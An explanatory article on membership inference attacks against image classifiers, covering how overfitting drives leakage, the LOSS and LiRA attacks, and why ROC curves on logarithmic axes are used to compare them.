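# Membership inference attacks on image classifiers: how overfitting raises their success, and how ROC curves show it

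## What is a membership inference attack, and when is an image classifier overfitted?

A membership inference attack takes a trained machine-learning model and one example, and guesses whether that example was in the model's training set, the examples its developer used to build it. Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier on scans from patients who all have the same cancer, perhaps to grade how advanced the disease is. Anyone who has a copy of one person's scan and can establish that it was in the training set learns that the person has that cancer. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which brought the attack to machine-learning classifiers, gives a similar example with clinical records instead of scans.

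According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the idea came from genetics, where researchers called it a tracing attack. NIST describes such attacks as "of great concern" when an organisation releases a model trained on user data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, expects organisations to guard against them, partly by preventing overfitting (*Information security and integrity*). The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* was last updated in March 2023 and has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

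What an attacker learns from membership depends on the dataset. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes two ways that membership can reveal confidential information. A record may contain a confidential field, such as a diagnosis, which the attacker can link to the person after establishing membership. Or the dataset may come from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction treatment programme, so that membership is itself confidential. With images the second probably matters more, since the attacker already has the picture. In a milder example from the ICO, a model built from hospital records predicts when patients will go home. A successful attack would show only that a person had visited one of those hospitals during the data collection. The ICO rates the risk lower for models trained on large numbers of people from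 the general population, and researchers dispute how often an attack outside the laboratory could do real harm.

Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Shokri and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out. If a model has learned a strong link between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about everybody with those traits, including people whose data the developer never had. No developer of a useful model can prevent that.

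### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its accuracy is the share of images it predicts correctly. Most attacks use the confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to the image's correct class, even if another class has a higher probability.

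The last layer of the network turns raw scores into probabilities with an operation called softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If a classifier with three classes gives an image a score of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the probabilities are about 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for frog. The confidence in the correct class is then 93.6% if the image shows a cat and 4.7% if it shows a dog.

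The loss measures how badly the classifier did on one image. For classifiers it is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence. The cat picture above has a loss of 0.066, and the same scores on a picture of a dog would mean a loss of 3.07. Some attacks use a third version of the same quantity, the logit, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a confidence of p. (Programmers often use "logits" for the raw scores as well.)

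| Confidence | Loss | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.303 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.60 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Between the last two rows, the loss hardly changes while the logit doubles. The logit therefore helps an attacker tell apart images that the network classifies with high confidence, which is useful because modern networks are often more than 99% confident on their training images. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, note that the logit also makes the scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the likelihood ratio attack requires.

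Training is a search for weights, the network's adjustable numbers, that make the loss on the training images small. The method is gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of training images, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the batch's loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the batch's loss

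Here η is the learning rate, a small constant. The program repeats this update many times, usually making repeated passes over the whole training set. To check whether the trained classifier works on other images, the developer keeps back a test set, which comes from the same source but is not used to update the weights. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, point out that getting 100% of the training images right is easy, since gradient descent on any large enough network eventually achieves it, but that doing well on the test set is hard.

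### The membership game

Researchers define a successful attack through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set out an early version. The later one by Carlini and colleagues, applied to images, runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some source of labelled images and trains a model on it.
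2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an image at random from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh image from the same source that is not in the training set (a non-member).
3. The challenger sends the image and its true label to the attacker, and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The attacker queries the model, may also draw more images from the source, and answers "member" or "non-member".
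5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

Random guessing wins half the time, so Yeom and colleagues score an attacker by the advantage, which is twice the probability of winning, minus one. Guessing scores 0, a perfect attacker scores 1, and an attacker who wins 60% of games scores 0.2. The advantage also equals the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly identifies) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members).

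Members and non-members should come from the same source. If the members were daylight photographs and the non-members night ones, an attacker could win without ever querying the model, and the score would not measure leakage. In Yeom and colleagues' version, when the coin lands tails, the challenger draws an image from the source without checking whether it is in the training set. They prove that the image alone then carries no information about the coin, so any advantage must come from the model. Carlini and colleagues exclude the training set from this draw, which can give the attacker a slight advantage without the model, because an image that the source produces often is more likely to be a member. The two versions differ very little in practice, since the chance of drawing the same example twice is normally tiny.

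The attacker in this game knows the image's true label and has query access to the classifier, which means the attacker can submit any image and read the full list of probabilities. The attacker needs the label to identify which probability is the confidence. Shokri and colleagues also give their attack the label, because the typical pattern of probabilities depends heavily on the image's true class. An attack that relies on query access is called a black-box attack; in a white-box attack, the attacker can also inspect the weights. Jebreel and Sánchez treat the black-box case as standard because they consider it more feasible and think seeing the weights brings marginal gains at best.

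Another assumption is that the attacker has similar data. With images from the same source, an attacker can train shadow models, which imitate the target model, and study how they respond to images known to be in their training sets. To imitate the target closely, the attacker needs to know something about how the developer trained it. Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker either knows the type of model and the training algorithm or can use the same commercial training service as the developer, even without knowing how the service works. In Yeom and colleagues' game, the attacker also knows the size of the training set. The fair coin is another generous assumption, since most images a real attacker might test would be non-members.

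### Three measures of overfitting

A classifier overfits when it does better on its training images than on new images from the same source. The ICO describes an overfitted model as one that has come close to remembering particular training examples instead of learning general patterns, which can happen when there are too few examples or too many features. Nearly every network overfits to some extent, and researchers have three common ways to measure how much.

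The accuracy gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) trained a network on small photographs without the usual augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering the training images). The network classified 100% of its training images and 76.55% of the test images correctly, an accuracy gap of 23.45 points.

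The loss gap is the average loss on new images minus the average loss on training images. In their theory, Yeom and colleagues define overfitting as this gap, also averaged over all the training sets the developer might have drawn. Jebreel and Sánchez trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, and measured an average loss of 0.2272 on test images and 0.0032 on training images, a loss gap of 0.2240.

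The loss ratio uses the same two numbers as the loss gap but divides them instead of subtracting. For these CIFAR-10 classifiers it is 0.2272 / 0.0032, or 71. A ratio of 1 would mean no overfitting by this measure.

The three measures can rank the same classifiers differently. Jebreel and Sánchez report losses and accuracies for several set-ups, and the gaps below are differences between those figures. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with a hundred classes.

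| Classifiers from Jebreel and Sánchez | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 6.31 | 0.2240 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger measures against overfitting | 4.69 | 0.1184 | 1.88 |
| CIFAR-100, standard training | 27.45 | 1.0974 | 10.16 |

The CIFAR-100 classifiers are by far the most overfitted when measured by accuracy gap or loss gap, but the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers are the most overfitted when measured by loss ratio. The accuracy gaps in the first two rows differ by less than two points, while the loss ratios differ by a factor of almost 38.

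Accuracy measures only whether the correct class ranked first, so a correct answer at 55% confidence counts the same as one at 99.9%. Loss distinguishes between them. For the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average training loss corresponds to 99.7% confidence in the correct class and the average test loss to about 80%, though a small number of confident mistakes can greatly lower the second figure. The ratio of test loss to training loss becomes very sensitive to small changes in training loss when that loss is close to zero. If further training halved the training loss from 0.0032 to 0.0016 and left the test loss unchanged, the ratio would jump from 71 to 142, while the gap between the two losses would grow by less than 1%.

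None of the measures has a natural cut-off for overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues count a model as non-overfitted if its accuracy gap is at most 10 points, a limit they describe as permissive. Carlini and colleagues use "non-overfit" for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a gap of 8 points. The standard CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table would count as non-overfitted by either standard, yet Jebreel and Sánchez call them severely overfitted because of their loss ratio. A claim that an attack works on "non-overfitted" classifiers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

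### The CIFAR images and the half split

Most membership inference experiments on image classifiers use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton assembled from a larger collection of tiny images from the web. Each has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 images. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of 600 images, and some classes, such as maple, oak and willow, are hard to tell apart at that size. A network tends to overfit CIFAR-100 more, at least as measured by the gap between training and test accuracy, because it has a tenth as many examples of each class to learn from.

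Researchers usually play the membership game with these images by training the target model on a random half and using the other half as non-members. Carlini and colleagues trained on 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. Rahmani and colleagues pooled all 60,000 images and trained each target on 30,000, because a larger training set makes overfitting less likely. Splitting the images at random means that members and non-members come from the same source, as the game requires, and splitting them in half gives equal numbers of each, which matches the game's fair coin. Researchers can also reuse an image as a member for one model and a non-member for another. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models for each set-up and arranged the halves so that every image was a member for exactly 128 of them and a non-member for the rest. This makes it possible to compare how models respond to the same image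 with and without having trained on it.

A network trained on half the images will generally overfit more than the same network trained on all of them, so the leakage in these experiments is likely to be somewhat higher than it would be for a developer who used the full dataset.

Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a particular picture of a frog was in a training set. Carlini and colleagues concede that CIFAR-10 is not sensitive, but use it as a strong baseline for how machine-learning models behave in general. Jebreel and colleagues find the use of such datasets understandable, since public data lets other researchers repeat experiments and compare attacks on equal terms. Researchers also regularly use more sensitive datasets, including shopping records and hospital stays in Texas, but these are tables of simple features, and Rahmani and colleagues consider their structure too simple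 for studying privacy. The attacks use the model's probabilities and don't require knowing what a picture means, so there is good reason to expect a method that works on CIFAR-10 to work on medical scans.

It is harder to say how well the attack would work on scans, partly because the training sets may be much smaller. Half of CIFAR-10 is at least 25,000 images, and a hospital may have far fewer patients with a given disease. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that models trained on small hospital cohorts often show high memorisation, which would leave patients more exposed than the CIFAR figures suggest.

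## Why does overfitting reveal which images were used in training?

Each gradient descent update lowers the loss on a batch of training images. Members appear in these batches repeatedly, so the updates lower their loss directly. The loss on a non-member, which never appears in a batch, falls only when something the network learned from the members also applies to it, for example that frogs are often green. Early in training, the network learns mostly general patterns, and the loss falls for both groups. Later, more of the improvement comes from details of particular training images, so the members' loss keeps falling while the non-members' loss levels off or rises. An unusually low loss is therefore some evidence that an image was a member.

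The members' loss keeps falling even after the network classifies all of them correctly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) tracked a common image network, ResNet-50, over 350 epochs (passes over the training set). By epoch 300, the network classified every training image correctly. Over the next 50 epochs, its confidence on some of those images still rose from lower levels to the highest.

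At this stage, the network can lower its loss by scaling up the raw scores, as *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) explains. In the earlier example, an image had scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. If it shows a cat, doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7% and cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003. If it shows a dog, the classifier is wrong, and doubling the scores raises the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. Once the network classifies every member correctly, scaling up lowers the loss on all of them but raises it on the non-members that the network still misclassifies. The gap between the two groups' average losses can therefore grow while the accuracy gap stays the same. But scaling also makes the network more confident about the non-members it classifies correctly, so by itself it does little to separate those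 from members.

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained a DenseNet, a compact type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and drew histograms of the logits of members and non-members at several epochs. As training went on, the accuracy gap grew, the two histograms moved further apart and attacks became more successful.

They also compared the DenseNet with a ResNet that has over 14 times as many parameters (mostly weights). The table includes the advantage at the attacker's best threshold and the AUC, a measure of attack success on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

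| Network from Khalil and colleagues | DenseNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 770,000 | about 11,170,000 |
| Training accuracy | 99.97% | 99.26% |
| Test accuracy | 87.91% | 82.79% |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 12.06 | 16.47 |
| Attack AUC | 60.27% | 64.45% |
| Attack advantage (points) | 22.07 | 28.31 |

The ResNet overfits more and leaks more about which images were used in training. Khalil and colleagues attribute this to its size, but the two networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. For both networks, the advantage is at least 10 points larger than the accuracy gap, so the attacks used information in the probabilities beyond whether the classifier was right.

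### The two simplest attacks

The simplest attack calls an image a member if the target model classifies it correctly. Its true-positive rate is the share of members that the model classifies correctly, which is the training accuracy. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the model classifies correctly, which is the test accuracy. The attack's advantage is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so it equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

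Rahmani and colleagues trained a network without augmentation that had 100% training accuracy and 76.55% test accuracy. If an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and labels an image a member whenever the network classifies it correctly, the attack identifies all 10,000 members but also mislabels 7,655 non-members. Its advantage is therefore 23.45 percentage points. It labels 12,345 of the 20,000 images correctly, a balanced accuracy of about 61.7%. Because the network makes no mistakes on its training images, every "non-member" label is right, but only 57% of the "member" labels are.

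This correctness attack needs only the predicted class, so a developer can't stop it by hiding or rounding the probabilities. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* that no defence can be effective unless it closes the gap between training and test accuracy.

The second attack, the LOSS attack, labels an image a member if its loss is below a threshold that is the same for all images. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the average training loss, which developers often publish. For the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, this means labeling an image a member whenever the confidence is above 99.7%. Unlike the correctness attack, the LOSS attack takes into account how confident a correct answer is. It is much less useful when the attacker can accept very few false positives.

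Li and colleagues compared both attacks on five network designs, each trained on 10,000 images. They measured advantage as accuracy above 50%, so the figures here are twice theirs. The last row gives results for the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues, which uses the full list of probabilities.

| Average over five designs (points) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 21.8 | 61.8 |
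| Advantage of correctness attack | 22.4 | 61.6 |
| Advantage of LOSS attack | 31.2 | 66.2 |
| Advantage of shadow-model attack | 27.6 | 59.8 |

The correctness attack does almost exactly as well as the accuracy gap predicts. The LOSS attack adds about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, and on both it beats the shadow-model attack, which takes far more computation. By this average measure, most of these attacks' advantage over guessing came from the networks making more mistakes on new images than on training images.

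### Proof that overfitting is enough

Yeom and colleagues prove that some leakage is unavoidable when a classifier overfits. Their result applies to any loss that can't exceed some number B. The attacker queries the model, works out the image's loss, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. An image with zero loss always gets the answer "member", and one with a loss of B always gets "non-member". Averaging over many images gives:

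true-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on members) / B

false-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on non-members) / B

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage:

advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

The difference in brackets is the loss gap, also known as the generalisation error, so the attack's advantage is this error divided by B. If the error is above zero, the attack does better than guessing.

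The correctness attack is the special case where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so B is 1. The attacker then always says "non-member" for a wrong answer and "member" for a right one, and the generalisation error is the accuracy gap.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to cross-entropy, because that loss grows without bound as the confidence approaches zero. But the attacker can instead use one minus the confidence, which never exceeds 1. With this loss, the advantage equals the average confidence on members minus the average confidence on non-members.

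The theorem gives a minimum for the attacker's advantage, because it describes one attack and others may do better. This advantage is an average, so an attack can have a positive advantage and still be unreliable about every image.

Another theorem covers models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, and whose errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are more spread out on new examples than on training examples, an attacker who knows both spreads can call an example a member when its error is small enough. The attacker's advantage depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. It is zero when they are equal, about 32 points when the spread on new examples is twice as large, and close to 100 points when the ratio is very large. Yeom and colleagues also tried a threshold attack on image classifiers, using cross-entropy loss in place of the error. The results followed the predicted curve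 less closely than those for simpler models, but more closely than one might expect given that the losses don't follow a bell curve.

### Proof that overfitting is not necessary

A model can also leak its training set without overfitting in the usual sense. Yeom and colleagues prove this by imagining that the training software is malicious and that its author shares secret keys with the attacker. The software works as follows:

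1. For each training image, it uses a key to generate a second image that looks like random noise, and a random label to go with it.
2. It does this with several keys and adds all the noise images to the training set.
3. It trains the network in the normal way on the enlarged set.

To test an image, the attacker uses the keys to generate the same noise images and labels, then submits the noise images to the network. If the network returns the expected label every time, the attacker answers "member". If the network hadn't trained on these labels, it could get them right only by luck, so with ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass about once in a thousand times.

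Ordinary images never look like the noise images, so the classifier's behaviour on them barely has to change. In the formal proof, the model returns its secret outputs only for the special queries and otherwise behaves exactly like an honestly trained one. Its generalisation error can therefore stay almost the same while the attacker's advantage comes close to the maximum.

Yeom and colleagues tried the version with noise images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With three keys, the attacker's advantage reached at least 98 points on all three collections once the networks were large enough. Test accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The attack worked almost equally well on the larger MNIST networks, which had an accuracy gap below 2 points, and the CIFAR-10 ones, which had a gap of at least 46.

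The network does memorise the labels of the noise images, but a developer who compares accuracy on ordinary training and test images won't see it. The construction proves that a small accuracy gap can't guarantee privacy. It shows little about how much an honestly trained classifier leaks when the gap is small, and experiments are needed to measure that.

Differential privacy can guarantee a limit on an attack's success. It restricts how much any one example can change the distribution of models that training might produce, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets how strict the restriction is. Yeom and colleagues prove that no attack on a model trained this way can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. For an ε of 0.1, this bound is 10.5 percentage points. For an ε above about 0.69, it exceeds 100 points, so the bound no longer limits the advantage.

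### The early experiments

Shokri and colleagues had already connected leakage with overfitting in experiments. Their attacker queries each shadow model with its own training images and an equal number of other images, then labels the resulting lists of probabilities "in" for training images and "out" for the others. The attacker trains a separate attack model for each class to tell the two kinds of list apart, and applies it to the target model's output.

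For CIFAR, they used 100 shadow models and a small network with two convolutional layers. They varied the number of training images from 2,500 to 15,000 for CIFAR-10 and from 4,600 to 29,540 for CIFAR-100. Even with the largest training sets, test accuracy was only 60% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and they described the networks as heavily overfitted. The attack found nearly all the members, the images used in training. They also measured its precision, the share of "member" verdicts that were right, which guessing would have put at 50%. As the training set grew, precision for the median class fell from 78% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 97% on CIFAR-100.

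Attacks could achieve some of this success without shadow models. If the largest networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, the correctness attack would have had a precision of about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on CIFAR-100. Yeom and colleagues' LOSS attack came closer to the precision of attacks that use shadow models. It found nearly all the members with a precision of 69% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, using one query per image and no shadow models. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack therefore mislabelled about 44% and 14% of the non-members as members. Other researchers adopted the simpler approach, and most of the attacks in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) just apply a threshold to the confidence.

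Shokri and colleagues also found that overfitting did not fully explain the leakage. On a set of shopping records with 100 classes, a model from Google's training service had 99.9% training accuracy and 65.6% test accuracy, while one from Amazon's service had 100% and 50.4%. The Amazon model was more overfitted, but the Google model leaked more. They concluded that more overfitting means more leakage only among models of the same type.

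Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that nobody would use classifiers as overfitted as those in many earlier experiments. They tested better ones and gave the attacker a lot of help, including access to the weights and the true membership of up to 80% of the images. They also reported separate results for images the target classified correctly and those it misclassified.

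One experiment tested attacks on networks at different points in training. An AlexNet, an older network design, began to overfit CIFAR-10 at about epoch 80, when its test loss stopped improving. Before then, the attacks did little better than guessing. Afterwards, they improved on misclassified images, but not much on correctly classified ones. This seriously limits the attacks, because an overfitted network misclassifies hardly any of its training images. After epoch 160, most of the networks misclassified only a handful.

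A ResNet with 99.43% training accuracy and 93.89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 99.1% on the members it classified correctly and 98.0% on the non-members it classified correctly. This small gap helps explain why an attack using the probabilities was right only about 51.8% of the time on these images. An attack that used gradients did better on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, reaching about 70% accuracy on correctly classified images with a false-positive rate of about 6%. Still, Rezaei and Liu concluded that accurate attacks on all training images would require a "revolutionary" new approach.

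Early membership inference attacks mostly applied one rule to every image, or one to every image in a class. But a confidence of 98% may be low for an easy picture and remarkably high for a confusing one, and a shared rule treats them alike. Later attacks got more information from the same output probabilities. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues uses shadow models to estimate what scores to expect for each image, with and without training on it. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, it found ten times as many training images as earlier attacks when both had to keep false positives very low.

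A result from Rahmani and colleagues shows that this success extends to correctly classified images. They used LiRA on a network with 100% training accuracy and 76.8% test accuracy, and it identified 18.28% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The network classified every member correctly, including those LiRA identified. Even if all the false positives were also correctly classified, the false-positive rate among correctly classified non-members would be only 0.13%. LiRA therefore flagged members at least about 140 times as often as it flagged correctly classified non-members.

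## Why are attacks compared on ROC curves with logarithmic axes?

Most attacks give each image a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and label the image a member if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more members but also mislabels more non-members as members. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds by plotting the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members found, against the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members mislabelled.

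Suppose an attacker tests five members and five non-members. The table ranks the ten images by confidence, which the attacker uses as the score. Each row gives the true-positive and false-positive rates when the attacker answers "member" for that image and every image above it.

| Confidence | Truth | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | member | 20% | 0% |
| 99.7% | member | 40% | 0% |
| 99.5% | non-member | 40% | 20% |
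| 99% | member | 60% | 20% |
| 97% | non-member | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | member | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | non-member | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | non-member | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | member | 100% | 80% |
| 20% | non-member | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the attacker calls nothing a member. As the threshold falls, each member on the list moves the curve up by 20 points and each non-member moves it right by 20 points, until it reaches the top right corner. If the scores were random, both rates would rise at the same pace on average, so guessing appears as a straight diagonal line between the corners.

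The advantage, TPR minus FPR, is the curve's height above this diagonal. In the example it peaks at 40 percentage points, at three different thresholds. All three have a balanced accuracy (the share of right answers when members and non-members are equally common) of 70%. But the attacker mislabels no non-members at the strictest threshold and two out of five at the loosest.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The example has 25 pairs of a member and a non-member, and the member scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 72%.

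### What logarithmic axes change

On a linear axis, FPRs below 0.1% take up a tenth of a millimetre of a graph 10 centimetres wide. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold step the same width. On the same graph, an axis from 0.001% to 100% has five steps of 2 centimetres each, so the FPRs below 0.1% take up 4 centimetres.

Carlini and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for the TPR as well, because an attack can be far better than guessing and still find only 1% or 2% of the members. Guessing remains a straight diagonal line, provided both axes cover the same range. A point's height above that line shows how many times larger the TPR is than the FPR, so a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.01% is as far above the line as a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 1%. If only the FPR axis is logarithmic, guessing appears as a curve that stays nearly flat along the bottom and rises steeply at the right.

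Logarithmic axes also have drawbacks. They squeeze the top of the graph, so that TPRs of 50% and 100% are only 6 millimetres apart at the scale above. They also never reach zero, so the graph can't show the threshold at which an attacker makes no false positives, and a curve whose TPR falls to zero leaves the bottom of the graph. The AUC is always the area under the curve on ordinary axes.

### The case against average measures

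Carlini and colleagues tested the LOSS attack, which applies one loss threshold to all images, on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. All of the images in the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

The attack had a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and did no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%. That range covers only the left fifth of a graph with linear axes, but 86% of the width when the FPR axis is logarithmic and starts at 0.001%.

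A network that fits its training images well rarely has a high loss on one of them, so a single loss threshold can confidently rule out membership. It can't confirm membership, because many images are so easy to classify that their loss is very low whether or not the network trained on them. LiRA avoids this problem by assessing each image separately.

Balanced accuracy hides the problem because it weights false positives and missed members equally. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers usually care much more about one kind of error. For example, someone trying to extract training data from a model may generate many candidates and use membership inference to pick out the real ones. Missing a few does little harm, but every false positive makes the results less useful.

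They also object that accuracy averages over people. They imagine an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Its accuracy is 0.1% × 100% + 99.9% × 50%, or 50.05%. A second attack, which is right 50.05% of the time about each person, has the same balanced accuracy. But in a population of a million, the first attack reliably determines whether each of 1,000 people's data was in the training set, while the second gives no reliable answer about anyone.

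The AUC has a similar weakness. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty, and guesses about all other images, has an AUC of only 50.05%. (Carlini and colleagues give about 51%, but 0.1% + 99.9% × 50% = 50.05%.) The part of the curve with FPRs below 0.1% can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the AUC, even if the attack finds every member there. When an attack only guesses, three quarters of its AUC comes from FPRs above 50%, where it mislabels most non-members.

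The two kinds of measure can rank real attacks in opposite orders. Carlini and colleagues ran several older attacks on the same networks as LiRA. One, by Long and colleagues, can't have a high average accuracy because it tests only the most unusual 10% of images and makes no confident guess about the rest.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
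|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the LOSS attack is more than 23 percentage points more accurate than the attack by Long and colleagues, but it finds no members at the low FPR. AUC can be just as uninformative. Carlini and colleagues tried several versions of LiRA whose AUCs were between 68% and 72%, but whose TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks on CIFAR-10 that both had an AUC of about 81%, although one of them failed at low FPRs.

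In the slides for a talk on their work, Carlini and colleagues describe attack accuracy as "almost completely predicted by just looking at the train-test gap". That is too strong for their own CIFAR-10 example. The network's 8-point gap between training and test accuracy would predict a balanced attack accuracy of 54%, which the correctness attack achieved, but the LOSS attack reached 60%.

Simple attacks can still be useful to a developer. The LOSS attack is good at ruling out non-members, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) uses the share of non-members it correctly rules out to predict LiRA's TPR at FPRs from 10% down to 0.01%.

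Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve on logarithmic axes, with the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. They prefer TPR and FPR to precision because neither depends on what share of the examples are members. The TPR at a single FPR can be unsteady, however, and *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve.

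The same argument applies to privacy guarantees. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci object to an earlier guarantee that limited only the attacker's accuracy. An attacker could stay within that limit and still identify a few people with certainty, so their own guarantee limits the whole ROC curve.

### Weak leakage about everyone, strong leakage about a few

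A simple model makes the difference between AUC and low-FPR performance easier to see. Suppose the scores of non-members follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of members follow the same curve shifted up by d. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a threshold of t, the FPR is Φ(−t) and the TPR is Φ(d − t). Combining the two gives the equation of the ROC curve:

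TPR = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

The AUC is Φ(d/√2). *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas in a more general form.

For an FPR of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(FPR) is −3.09, so the attacker must set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' mean. If d is 1, this threshold is 2.09 standard deviations above the members' mean, and only 1.8% of members pass it.

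The model is a simplification, but Leemann and colleagues prove that the curve for a single gradient descent update approaches this form.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, 5% of members have a shift of 6, which makes them almost perfectly recognisable, and the other 95% score exactly like non-members.

| Members' scores | Best balanced accuracy | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
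|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifted by 0.5 | 59.9% | 63.8% | 21.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| All shifted by 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 38.9% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| All shifted by 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 76.4% | 37.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| 5% shifted by 6, the rest by 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

The mixed case shows the least leakage of the four when measured by accuracy or AUC. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the attack finds 5.1% of members, nearly three times as many as when every member has a shift of 1. At 0.001%, it finds four times as many as when every member has a shift of 2.

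On logarithmic axes, the mixed case is almost flat on the left, while the other three curves fall steeply. The slope of a real curve is therefore a clue to how evenly the leakage is spread. LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% to 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%. If every member had the same shift, a TPR of 8.4% at the higher FPR would imply a TPR of about 0.5% at the lower one, and an AUC of about 89%. The actual curve is flatter and LiRA's AUC was much lower, which suggests that the network exposes some images far more than others.

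### How few mistakes the left end rests on

The left end of a ROC curve is also the hardest part to measure. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members for their CIFAR-10 network. An FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false positives among them, 0.01% allows two, and 0.001% allows none.

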